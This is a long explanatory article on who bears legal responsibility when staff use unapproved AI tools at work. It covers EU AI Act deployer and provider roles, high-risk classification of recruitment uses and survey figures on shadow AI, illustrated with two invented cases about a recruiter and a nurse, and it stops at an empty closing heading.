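# Who is responsible when staff use general-purpose AI without their organisation's authorisation

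## What unauthorised use is and who could answer for it

Unauthorised use of AI at work means using an AI tool for a work task when the organisation has not approved the tool, or has not approved it for that purpose. The trade press calls it "shadow AI", after "shadow IT", the older term for software and devices that staff adopt without the IT department's approval. Most of it involves chatbots such as ChatGPT, on which anyone can open a free account in a few minutes. A growing part involves agents, which are programs that use a language model's output to edit files, run commands or send messages through other software, with the employee's own access rights.

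Much of this use probably does no harm, but legal questions arise when it goes wrong. Canale and Soulis (2026) report in *Detecting Shadow AI* that Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023, after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. In that case, the company itself bore the risk. In others, an outsider such as a job applicant or a patient suffers the loss, and three parties may have to answer for it: the developer who built the tool, the employee who chose it, and the employer who benefited from the work but did not choose the tool. Several separate bodies of law, rather than a single rule of EU law, divide responsibility among them, and not always in the same way.

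Much of the vocabulary comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. A general-purpose AI system is a usable product built on such a model, such as a chatbot. The provider, or "developer" in everyday language, is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. OpenAI is the provider of both ChatGPT and the models behind it. The deployer is the person or body using an AI system under its authority, unless the use is part of a personal non-professional activity. Lawyers can argue over whether the employer or the employee is the deployer when the employer never agreed to the use.

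### Four situations

This section distinguishes four kinds of "unauthorised" use, because a court or regulator may see an open breach of a ban differently from a habit that the whole office shares.

In forbidden use, an employee uses a tool that the employer has told staff not to use. Some of the blind and low-vision software professionals interviewed for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) said they did this secretly at companies with a total ban, because they did not want to lose the productivity the tools gave them. A ban gives the employer grounds for discipline and some evidence that it took care. It is less clear that a ban should count against an outsider, who had no part in it and could not enforce it.

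Staff may also use AI where their employer has made no rule about it. In Pew Research Center's *Workers' experience with AI chatbots in their jobs*, half of US workers said their employer neither encourages nor discourages chatbots. An employer cannot easily discipline someone for breaking a rule it never made, although general duties such as confidentiality still bind the employee. It is also hard to tell whether an employer has no rule or has one that staff never heard about. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of a software organisation, 41 of 65 respondents said they knew of no AI policy and another 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details. The study measured awareness, so a policy may well have existed. The difference could matter a great deal in a dispute, because an employer that only posted its policy on the intranet is in a different position from one that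 trained its staff on it, and from one that had no policy.

Tolerated use means that managers know and let it continue, whatever the written policy says. One interviewee in the study of blind and low-vision professionals, to whom colleagues occasionally report, had "turned a blind eye" several times and expected to keep doing so as long as the work improved. This may be common. MarketingProfs reports that 57% of respondents in a survey of 1,003 employed US adults said their direct manager knew of their unapproved AI use and supported it. The survey was carried out in August 2025 and published by the security news site Cybernews. An employee whose manager tolerated the use will argue that the manager's consent was the organisation's consent, and an employer that knew of the practice will find it harder to claim that the harm was unexpected.

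The remaining situation is off-purpose use, where the employer has approved the tool but not for the task in question. The questionnaire in *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of ChatGPT at work, lists limits an employer may set: reserving the tool for certain departments, requiring training first, allowing only documents up to a set level of confidentiality, or restricting the sharing of output outside the organisation. An employee can break any of these on an enterprise account, which the organisation buys under a business contract with administrative controls. Since the employer chose the provider and may be able to see the account's activity, it can hardly claim to have no connection with the tool.

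One workplace can pass through several of these. For example, a company may ban chatbots in January, and by June its team leaders may be asking for summaries they know a chatbot wrote.

### Who answers, and in what sense

"Responsible" has three meanings here, and the answer to "who?" can change with each.

A regulatory duty is an obligation to the public, which an authority enforces with fines or orders. The AI Act and data protection law mainly impose duties of this kind. An authority can act even if nobody has been harmed, and any fine goes to the state, so a victim gains nothing from it directly.

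To be compensated, the person who suffered the loss must bring a claim and prove it. The claim may rest on fault, such as a hospital's failure to supervise its staff, but some claims can succeed without fault by the defendant. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product, however careful the manufacturer was. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong its employee committed, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Someone outside the organisation may therefore have several possible defendants for one injury, and will usually prefer the one with money or insurance.

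Within the organisation, the employer may warn or dismiss the employee, and may try to recover from them what it has paid to the victim. Lawyers call such a claim recourse, meaning a claim by whoever has paid against someone else who shares responsibility. An employer can in principle seek recourse against the developer too, although the terms of the account may prevent this.

People at work tend to merge these meanings. In Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026*, a survey of lawyers, accountants, compliance staff and similar professionals, 47% said that final responsibility for an error in AI-assisted work lies with the individual professional. That is an unsurprising view of professional ethics, but it may be quite wrong about who will pay a fine or compensate a client, because those costs often fall on the organisation first.

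Of the four parties, the injured outsider is the least able to find out that someone used an AI tool. The developer, the employer and the employee can each know or find out, but a rejected applicant sees only the rejection. Secrecy inside the organisation therefore makes it harder for outsiders to prove that AI was used, which is one reason to ask how widespread the secrecy is.

### How common it is

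The largest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne with the consultancy KPMG. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The press often quotes two of its results: 44% of employees had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies or guidelines, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

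The workplace findings come from employed respondents, who numbered more than 32,000 according to Melbourne Business School. The question about breaches covered only those who use AI. About 27% of employees said they never use it, so 44% of users is roughly a third of all employees. The question asked how often respondents had committed a breach, and the 44% includes 13% who answered "rarely"; the other 31% said sometimes or more often. For hiding AI use, 19% answered "rarely" and 42% said sometimes or more often.

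The 44% also includes use that was not forbidden. Only 6% of employees said that their organisation bans generative AI, while 34% reported a policy or guidance on its use, 41% reported none and 19% did not know. The researchers also counted uploading company information or copyrighted material to public tools as contravening policy, and a third of employees in organisations without a policy reported such behaviour. The result that best reflects the uncertainty in many workplaces is that 56% had used AI tools at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

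Thomson Reuters asked more directly about tools that the organisation had not sanctioned. In its survey of 1,816 professionals in 62 countries in March and April 2026, 34% said they use such tools. Its companion paper on 404 respondents in corporate departments across 36 countries puts the figure at 36%. Zimick (2026), in *Corporate Inaction on AI Casts a Long Shadow*, describes this group as working in corporate tax, legal and compliance functions, but it also includes global trade staff and the wider C-suite. The gap between 34% and 36% is too small to be meaningful, because even a perfectly random sample of 404 people would have a margin of error of nearly five percentage points either way. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to these same professions, and the report argues at length that general-purpose tools are not good enough for them. This gives the company a reason to ask the question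 and put the answer on the front page, though it does not make the number false.

Other vendors' figures vary widely with the wording and the sample. In the Cybernews survey, 59% of respondents used unapproved tools. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports a survey of 6,000 employees by the computer maker Lenovo, which put use outside the IT department's control at between a fifth and a third.

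A survey by researchers with no product to sell provides a useful check. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses responses from about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including HR professionals, office clerks and lawyers. In late 2024, about 43% said their employer encouraged chatbots, 21% said it allowed them and only 6% said it prohibited them. Where the employer neither encouraged chatbots, supplied one nor offered training, about 41% of workers had used one at work at least once, and 7% did so daily. Some of those employers allowed chatbots, so these figures do not measure unauthorised use, but they show how many workers use chatbots without their employer promoting them.

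Employers report less unauthorised use. In *Beschäftigte nutzen vermehrt Schatten-KI* (2025), the German digital industry association Bitkom surveyed 604 companies with at least 20 employees by telephone in the summer of 2025, asking whether staff used generative AI for work through private accounts or similar means. The practice was widespread in 8% of companies, while 17% knew of isolated cases, 17% suspected it and 29% were sure it did not happen. Managers can report only what they see. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. All but one of the organisations reported unsanctioned use. The interviewees described staff working with public chatbots, and the researchers found no sign of agents or of use in safety-critical functions.

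None of these surveys measures how often the practice causes harm. They count a respondent who once had a chatbot tidy up an email the same as one who pastes in patient records every week. Self-reports also depend on whether people know the rules, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that their figures may be too low because people want to present themselves well even in an anonymous survey. It seems safe to say that a substantial minority of office staff use AI without authorisation and that many of them do not mention it, but the surveys do not support a more exact figure.

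### Two cases

Two invented cases will serve to test each body of law.

A company in an EU member state forbids staff to use AI tools it has not approved, and one of its recruiters knows this. She has 200 applications for one post, so she pastes them into a general-purpose chatbot and asks it to rank them. She uses her own consumer account, which she opened as an individual on the provider's standard terms. She invites the top-ranked applicants for interview and rejects the others without reading their applications closely. The chatbot ranked applicants lower if they had foreign-sounding names. One of them, who is as well qualified as those invited, suffers discrimination on the ground of ethnic origin. The company learns that she used the chatbot only when he complains.

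A nurse works in a hospital, also in the EU. A doctor has prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug, and the vial contains 10 milligrams per millilitre. To work out how many millilitres to draw up, the nurse, who is short of time, asks a chatbot that the hospital has not approved. The chatbot answers 5 instead of 0.5. The nurse does not check the answer, and the patient receives ten times the prescribed dose and is injured. The example does not specify whether the hospital had banned chatbots, had no rule or knew that nurses used them, because who is responsible may depend on it.

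The recruiter used AI to judge people, and the harm is a lost chance and unequal treatment. The AI Act mainly addresses uses of this kind. The nurse used AI for arithmetic, and the harm is bodily injury to the patient, which is the kind of harm product liability law mainly covers.

### The laws and their dates

- **The AI Act** has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices and its duty on AI literacy, which concerns what staff know about the systems they use, have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties of providers of general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, and most other duties, including those on transparency, on 2 August 2026. The strict duties for high-risk systems come later, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them. As White & Case explain in *EU AI Omnibus enters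 into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that form part of regulated products such as medical devices.
- **Product liability**: the new Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which expressly treats software as a product, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The rules of 1985 continue to govern earlier ones.
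- **Data protection**: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect in July 2026.
- **Discrimination**: national laws that implement EU equality directives already apply to recruitment, with or without AI.
- **Employers' liability, employment and contract**: these remain largely matters of national law, and in common-law countries largely of court decisions. They already apply, and none of them needs a new statute to reach a chatbot.

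## Whether the employer or the employee is the deployer under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its workplace duties on the deployer, so an employer that is not the deployer of a chatbot has very few duties under the Act for what its staff do with it. In *The 'Bouncing Ball' Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the labour law researcher Yusifli (2024) points out that the Act mentions employers and workers without defining them, and does not link its own roles, which follow a product-safety approach, to the employment relationship. Yusifli finds that "deployer" is the role that fits an employer best. It fits well when a company buys software for its staff, but less well when staff use a chatbot the company never chose.

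### The words of the definition

The definition of a deployer in Article 3(4) has three parts: "using" an AI system, "under its authority", and the exception for personal non-professional activity. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this wording.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret "using" broadly, as any use of a system after it has reached the market, including its integration into an organisation's work. For the purposes of the Act's bans, the term also covers misuse, whether or not it was foreseeable. The definition does not require a contract, payment or repeated use, so one afternoon with a free chatbot is enough. A company can use a system only through people, but the definition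 does not specify when an employee's use counts as the company's.

The exception for personal use rarely helps someone at work, because it depends on the activity and not on who owns the account. An exempt activity must be both personal and non-professional, and the Commission regards any occupational activity as professional. In the German handbook *Expertenwissen KI und Datenschutz*, Schwartmann, Benedikt and Köhler (2025) compare a privately bought AI tool with a private computer, since a work document is still a work document when it is written on a private computer. They count polishing the language of a work email as professional use. The recruiter who ranks applicants on her own consumer account is therefore using AI professionally, and someone must be the deployer unless the phrase "under its authority" rules out both her and the company.

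In English, "under its authority" could refer to authority over the system or over the people who use it. The other language versions are equally binding, and some point towards responsibility. The German text has "in eigener Verantwortung" ("on one's own responsibility"). Yesiltuna (2026), who compares translations of the word "deployer" itself, notes that the Dutch term, *gebruiksverantwoordelijke* (roughly "the one responsible for the use"), has the same structure as the Dutch word for a controller in data protection law. An employee who defies instructions arguably acts on her own responsibility, unlike one who follows them. However, "responsibility" can mean either what someone has taken on or what the law places on them whether they want it or not.

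### What the Commission means by authority

The Commission's guidelines on the Act's bans come closest to an official explanation of who counts as a deployer. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Act uses the same definition of a deployer throughout, so the explanation is also relevant to its other provisions.

Paragraph 17 describes authority over a system as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is actually used. Under paragraph 18, where an organisation is the deployer, employees who "act within the procedures and under the control" of the organisation are not deployers themselves. The organisation also remains the deployer when contractors operate the system on its behalf and under its responsibility and control.

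The guidelines do not address employees who act outside those procedures, and they give only weak support for inferring that such employees become deployers. Paragraph 18 concerns organisations that already use a system, such as a police force or a security company, and relieves their staff of the deployer's duties. It does not deal with a company that has deployed nothing.

Paragraph 34 adds that the Act covers anyone who acts on behalf of a professional deployer or under its authority. Here "authority" means authority over a person. The recruiter is under her employer's authority in this sense, but her chatbot account is not under the employer's authority in the sense of paragraph 17. The definition can therefore be read in three ways.

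### Every use for the employer's work

On the widest reading, the employer is the deployer whenever staff use AI for its work, whether or not it authorised the tool. AI Act Register Pilot, a vendor of compliance software, states without qualification that if three employees use an assistant nobody authorised, the company is its deployer. The vendor sells a product that detects such tools, so it has a commercial interest in this reading.

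*KI-Compliance durch KI-Kompetenz*, by the German lawyers Ruttloff, Wagner and two colleagues (2026), gives better support for treating the employer as the deployer. It states that a company is the deployer of a system that the company employs and its staff operate. This assumes that the company has chosen to employ the system, which is the point in dispute. The paper also reports that the Commission, in its published answers on AI literacy, expects companies whose staff use ChatGPT for work to warn them about risks such as invented answers. The literacy duty binds only providers and deployers, so the Commission must regard these companies as deployers. This helps show that a company is the deployer when it knows about the use, but it is much weaker evidence when the company has forbidden the use.

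The best argument for the wide reading is that it gives outsiders a deployer they can find. Once the high-risk rules apply, deployers will have to tell job applicants that they are using a high-risk system to help decide about them. The Austrian regulator RTR explains in *Deployer obligations* that, under Article 86, a person significantly affected by such a decision can also demand an explanation from the deployer. If the recruiter were the deployer, a rejected applicant would have to demand it not from the company but from an employee whose name the applicant may not know and who may since have left. The employer is also better able to prevent unauthorised use, because it can block websites, supply an approved tool and train its staff. The Commission wants the roles under the bans interpreted in light of who is best placed to take such measures.

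However, this reading makes the words "under its authority" almost redundant. It also gives an employer duties that it cannot perform, since a company cannot monitor a system it does not know about. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because an authority setting a fine must consider what the company did to prevent the breach, so a careful employer in breach might pay little or nothing. It is still hard to see how a company that banned a tool took responsibility for deciding to deploy it.

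### Only use the employer has accepted

A narrower reading makes the employer the deployer only if it has adopted the tool, relies on it or knowingly lets the use continue. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #22* (2025), considers it unclear whether even permitting staff to use free browser tools, such as AI translators, makes an employer a deployer. Employers that merely allow or tolerate such tools may lack the authority required of a deployer, but if a tool is integral to the work, that suggests the employer has it.

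*Who is a deployer within the meaning of the European AI Regulation?*, a Swiss legal commentary on cdbf.ch, also requires a deployer to have some control over the system, not merely benefit from its results. In its example, a customer puts questions to a bank's chatbot, and the bank is likely to be the deployer because it controls how the chatbot responds. An employer that receives a report without knowing that a chatbot wrote it seems, like the customer, only to benefit from the results. The recruiter is less like the customer, because she uses the provider's system without going through another business, and she alone decides what to ask, which data to enter and what to do with the ranking.

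Freshfields' doubt about permission seems too generous to employers. A company that knows about a tool, could stop its use and accepts the resulting work has in effect decided to let its staff deploy it. It is harder to decide whose knowledge counts. The Cybernews survey suggested that direct managers often know of unapproved use, but the Act has no rule on whether a manager's knowledge counts as the company's.

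This reading also gives employers a reason not to ask whether their staff use chatbots, because an employer that never asks is not a deployer but becomes one if it asks, finds widespread use and writes rules for it. A court could limit this by treating deliberate ignorance as acceptance of the use.

### The employee who disobeys

On the remaining reading, an employee who uses AI against instructions is the deployer. The text allows this because a deployer can be a natural person, and an employee who defies a ban has decided alone to use the tool and how to use it. Schwartmann and colleagues come close to this view. They argue that anyone who uses an AI system at work operates it, as a carpenter operates a saw. They add that an employee who ignores company instructions and uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, with far heavier duties. But they wrote before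 the Commission's guidelines, and the comparison with the saw is too broad because, under paragraph 18, a carpenter who works as instructed would not be the deployer.

Many of a deployer's duties are an awkward fit for one person. The recruiter has no staff to train and no works council to inform. The employee could still be the deployer, because a freelancer has the same difficulty and is plainly a deployer. Article 26(7) also refers to "deployers who are employers", which implies that some deployers are not employers.

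A more serious objection is that a company could escape its duties by publishing a ban and never enforcing it. Paragraph 18 partly answers this, because it mentions control as well as procedures. An employee who breaks the procedures may still be under the company's control if it sets her tasks, checks her work and could have blocked the website. On that view, employees become deployers only when they act outside the company's control, for example by using a private phone and hiding the result.

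The narrower reading best fits the wording and the Commission's explanation, if knowingly tolerating the use counts as accepting it. Under that reading, the employee is the most likely deployer where the employer enforces a genuine ban. A court that gave more weight to protecting applicants could still choose the widest reading. It might also find that both employer and employee are deployers. The definition does not exclude this, but it provides no way to divide the duties between them.

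### The four situations and the two cases

The table applies each reading to the four kinds of unauthorised use.

| Situation | Every use for work is the employer's | Only accepted use is the employer's | Disobedient use is the employee's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden use | Employer | Probably the employee | Employee |
| No rule | Employer | Employer if the work relies on the tool or managers know of the use; otherwise doubtful | Probably the employer, since the employee has broken no rule |
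| Tolerated use | Employer | Employer, although Freshfields has doubts | Employer if the manager's consent counts as the organisation's; otherwise the employee |
| Off-purpose use | Employer | Employer for the tool, but open to argument for the task | Employee, if the limit was clear |

Cases where an employee uses an approved system for a forbidden task are difficult because the employer decided to deploy the system but did not control how the employee used it. Under paragraph 17, authority covers both the decision to deploy and the manner of use, so the employer can argue that it had no authority over the forbidden task. That argument may well fail, because the account belongs to the employer and the Commission already interprets "use" broadly enough to include misuse under the Act's prohibitions.

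The recruiter knew that her company prohibited the chatbot. The company is still the deployer on the widest reading, but she probably is on the other two. Her position would improve if her team leader had known she was using the chatbot to get through 200 applications and had accepted it, because that would make it a case of tolerated use. It would also improve if the company had never tried to enforce the ban.

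In the nurse's case, the hospital is probably the deployer if it knew that nurses used chatbots for calculations and let them continue. If it had banned such use and enforced the ban, the nurse is probably the deployer. The answer may matter less than in the recruiter's case, because the Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and a chatbot that does arithmetic may not be one.

### What a deployer has to do now

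The literacy duty in Article 4 applies to every deployer, whatever the system's risk. The original text required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The amended text has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force*. The new text requires only measures to "support the development" of AI literacy and states that nobody has to guarantee a specific level in any individual. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that strict obligations did not suit every type of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

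The measures must still take account of what staff already know, where they use AI and whom it affects. Commenting on the old text, Freshfields suggested that a brief overview could be enough for internal use of ChatGPT, but that sensitive areas such as human resources may need fuller training on discrimination and oversight.

An employer cannot easily avoid Article 4 by denying that it is the deployer of one chatbot. If it has approved any AI system for work, it is the deployer of that system and must take AI literacy measures for the staff who use it. It is less clear whether those measures must also cover forbidden tools, because the duty concerns people who deal with AI systems on the deployer's behalf, which does not naturally describe an employee breaking a ban. Ruttloff and colleagues recommend comprehensive training as a precaution when a company cannot rule out that staff use a public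 tool such as ChatGPT.

The transparency duties in Article 50 also already apply. The Commission has published guidance on them, and there is a voluntary code of practice (Angene 2026, *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*). Deployers must disclose deepfakes and inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. They must also disclose that text is AI-generated when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A press officer who posts unreviewed chatbot text about a local health risk could therefore put the deployer in breach. The recruiter's private ranking and the nurse's calculation do not fall under these duties.

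The bans in Article 5 also bind deployers. One prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. A manager who uploads video of team meetings to a general-purpose system and asks which colleagues seem resentful may well break this ban. The Commission says the ban applies to the deployer even if the provider's terms exclude such use.

Two further bans, on sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent and on child sexual abuse material, have applied since 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). A deployer breaks them only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental generation does not count. If an employee makes a fake nude image of a colleague on a work laptop, the purpose is normally the employee's alone, which gives the company a good defence even on the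 widest reading. The exception for personal use may not protect the employee, because the Commission does not regard criminal activity as purely personal.

### What high-risk use will add

From December 2027, Article 26 will require the deployer of a high-risk system in an area such as recruitment to:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
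- make sure that any input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- suspend use and notify the provider or distributor and the authority if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them;
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace, if it is an employer;
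- tell people, such as job applicants, that it is using the system to make or help make decisions about them;
- cooperate with the authorities.

Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system.

An employer that does not know about the use will fail most of these duties as soon as the employee starts using the tool. The duty to keep logs is an exception, because the employer does not control the logs of an employee's consumer account. The duty to report serious incidents could apply as soon as the company discovers what happened. Under the Act, serious incidents include malfunctions that lead to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, and the recruiter's biased ranking may qualify.

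### Fines and the role of negligence

The maximum fine for breaking a ban in Article 5 is €35 million or, for a business, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The maximum for breaching Article 26 or Article 50 is €15 million or, for a business, 3% of turnover if that is higher. Small and medium-sized enterprises face the lower of the two amounts. The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is therefore €600,000 for a small company with a turnover of €20 million, and €60 million for a group with a turnover of €2 billion. An employee who counts as the deployer is not normally a business, so only the fixed amounts would apply. Penalties must be proportionate, so any actual fine should be a tiny fraction of those amounts.

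Article 99 does not expressly make negligence a condition for a fine. When an authority decides whether to fine and how much, the circumstances it considers, as appropriate, include whether the breach was intentional or negligent and the operator's degree of responsibility in light of its technical and organisational measures. The authority also considers how it learned of the breach, whether the operator cooperated and what the operator did to limit the harm. If the recruiter's company is the deployer, it will therefore want to show that it blocked public chatbots, trained its recruiters and reported the incident itself, since a ban that it never enforced will count for much less.

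Article 4 is not among the provisions for which Article 99 sets a maximum fine, but member states must provide penalties or other enforcement measures for any infringement of the Act, so national sanctions are possible. Germany's draft implementing law of February 2026 contained no explicit penalty for breaches of Article 4, according to Ruttloff and colleagues. They point out that poor training can still lead to a fine if it causes a breach of another duty, and that anyone can complain to the market surveillance authority about a breach of Article 4. In August 2026, Germany had no sanctions in force for breaches of the Act, according to *EU AI Act* (2026) by the BDA, the country's main employers' federation. The BDA, which has little reason to exaggerate its members' legal risk, warns that an employer that takes no literacy measures breaches a duty of care and may owe damages if harm results.

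## When a workplace prompt turns a general-purpose tool into a high-risk system

The AI Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include systems for ranking job applicants but not normally general-purpose chatbots. When the recruiter pastes 200 applications into her chatbot and asks for a ranking, three outcomes are possible. The chatbot may have been high-risk from the start, because its developer marketed it too broadly. Her prompt may have turned it into a high-risk system and made her or her employer its new provider. Or she may only have misused an ordinary chatbot, in which case nobody has any high-risk duties. The difference will start to matter in practice when the high-risk rules begin to apply to recruitment in December 2027.

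### How purpose decides the classification

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs a third-party safety assessment. It can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including education, law enforcement and employment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation on 19 May 2026, gives the most detailed official explanation.

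Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular to place targeted job advertisements, to analyse and filter applications and to evaluate candidates. The European Commission interprets evaluation broadly, to include systems that appreciably influence who gets the job, even if they don't make the decision. In one example, a job-matching tool is high-risk because recruiters rely on its rankings as a primary input, even though they can override them. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of Annex III, because it does not change what the system is for.

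Article 6(3) exempts some systems that fall under Annex III but have little influence on the outcome. The provider can claim an exemption if the system is intended for one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as confirming with an official register that an applicant is a member of the bar;
- improving the result of a completed human activity, such as polishing a text that a person has already drafted;
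- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as an audit of anonymised hiring data for signs of bias;
- preparing for an assessment, such as organising the information in CVs into a database that recruiters can search.

Ranking applicants does not qualify for the exemptions. The Commission considers that a system that scores or ranks its input does more than a narrow procedural task, and that a system that evaluates a specific case does more than prepare for an assessment. The exemptions also exclude any system that profiles people by automatically processing personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, and ranking applicants by suitability does this. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect.

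If the recruiter instead asked only for a table of each applicant's degree and years of experience, the chatbot would be doing much the same as the exempt CV database. But she could not claim the exemption herself by limiting her prompt. The provider has to claim it, document the assessment before the system goes on the market, and register the system in an EU database. The exemption also depends on what the whole system is intended to do, and the developer of an all-purpose chatbot can hardly claim that it is intended only for filing CVs.

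### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence of that intent is the provider's instructions, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The definition does not include the user's own plans.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse, under Article 3(13), is a use outside the intended purpose that can result from ordinary human behaviour. A developer that makes clear its chatbot is not for selecting job applicants can still expect some busy recruiters to use it that way. The provider of a high-risk system must take such misuse into account when it manages risks. But foreseeable misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk, so the developer of a chatbot outside that category does not owe applicants the duties that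 apply to high-risk systems, even if the recruiter's misuse was predictable.

A system is also not high-risk merely because it could perform a high-risk task. The European Commission gives the example of software for evaluating tenders, which could be used to judge a self-employed bidder. The software stays outside point 4(a) as long as it does not in effect select or evaluate the bidder instead of the proposal.

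### Broad marketing and usage policies

General-purpose systems do not fit this scheme well because their providers present them as useful for almost anything. Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, if a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes high-risk uses and the system is high-risk. According to the European Commission, this applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Foreseeability therefore counts against a provider that has not set clear limits, but it would not be enough on its own to make the system high-risk.

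The relevant materials include the terms of service and the usage policy, where a developer lists the uses it prohibits. Excluding high-risk uses there is not enough if its overall presentation, examples or product positioning promote them. The limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials. Suppose that a developer's terms forbid customers to use its chatbot to select job applicants, but its website offers HR departments a sample prompt for finding the ten best CVs. Under paragraph 12, the sample prompt would make the prohibition ineffective.

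A usage policy can also fail because of its wording. A policy that forbids hiring decisions "without human review" still allows them when a human reviews them. Since human involvement does not affect whether the system is classified as high-risk, such a policy arguably leaves recruitment within the intended purpose.

The classification is less clear when a developer excludes recruitment for consumer accounts but advertises it to enterprise customers. If both accounts give access to the same system, the exclusion is inconsistent with the advertising. If they count as separate systems, the consumer chatbot that the recruiter used may fall outside the high-risk category.

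Developers have grounds to challenge paragraph 12. Article 3(12) refers to the use "as specified" in the provider's materials, and a general description arguably specifies no use. Applied strictly, the paragraph would also make almost every chatbot without exclusions high-risk in several areas at once. Under recital 85 of the Act, however, general-purpose systems may be high-risk by themselves, and developers could avoid the rules too easily if they only had to keep their descriptions vague. The Commission's position seems strong where a developer advertises the high-risk use, but weaker where it has merely failed to mention it.

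The guidelines will not be binding even when final. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation closed on 23 July 2026 and the Commission said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year. Neither that version nor the separate guidelines that the Commission is preparing on Article 25 appears to have been published by early December. Article 25 concerns changes of purpose by someone other than the original provider.

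### Whoever changes the purpose becomes the provider

If the developer has properly excluded recruitment, the chatbot is not high-risk when the recruiter opens it, but it may still become so under Article 25(1)(c). A distributor, importer, deployer "or other third-party" becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it modifies the intended purpose of an existing system in a way that makes it high-risk. The provision expressly includes general-purpose systems. Because it extends to any third party, it could apply to the recruiter even if her employer is the deployer.

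The new provider takes on the duties in Article 16. It needs quality and risk management systems, technical documentation, a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, and an entry in the EU database. It must also make sure that the system keeps logs and that people can oversee it. Even a large company would find this difficult at present. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then.

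Under Article 25(2), the original developer is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system" but must cooperate closely with the new provider. This rule is in the text in force since July 2026, which the Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes as *Article 25*. The July amendments specified that this cooperation can include sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing and validation.

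The developer owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A single well-drafted exclusion can therefore help to keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category under paragraph 12 and, under Article 25(2), free the developer from helping anyone who brings the chatbot into that category.

This exception is awkwardly drafted. It disapplies the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original developer. Read literally, it would leave a developer that prohibited high-risk use as the provider but release one that did not. That is very unlikely to be the intention, and the rest of the sentence containing the exception mentions only the duties to cooperate and to hand over documentation. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) also treats the exception as a waiver of cooperation duties.

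Schnurr, a professor of information systems, identifies other gaps. The Act does not specify what form the exclusion must take, where the developer must put it, or whether technical safeguards must back it up. Article 25(4) separately requires a high-risk provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and assistance needed for compliance, with no equivalent exception for developers that exclude high-risk use. Such a developer might therefore still have to assist a company that builds its chatbot into a recruitment product. The Act also appears not to directly require the person who changes the purpose to tell the original developer.

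### Whether one prompt is enough

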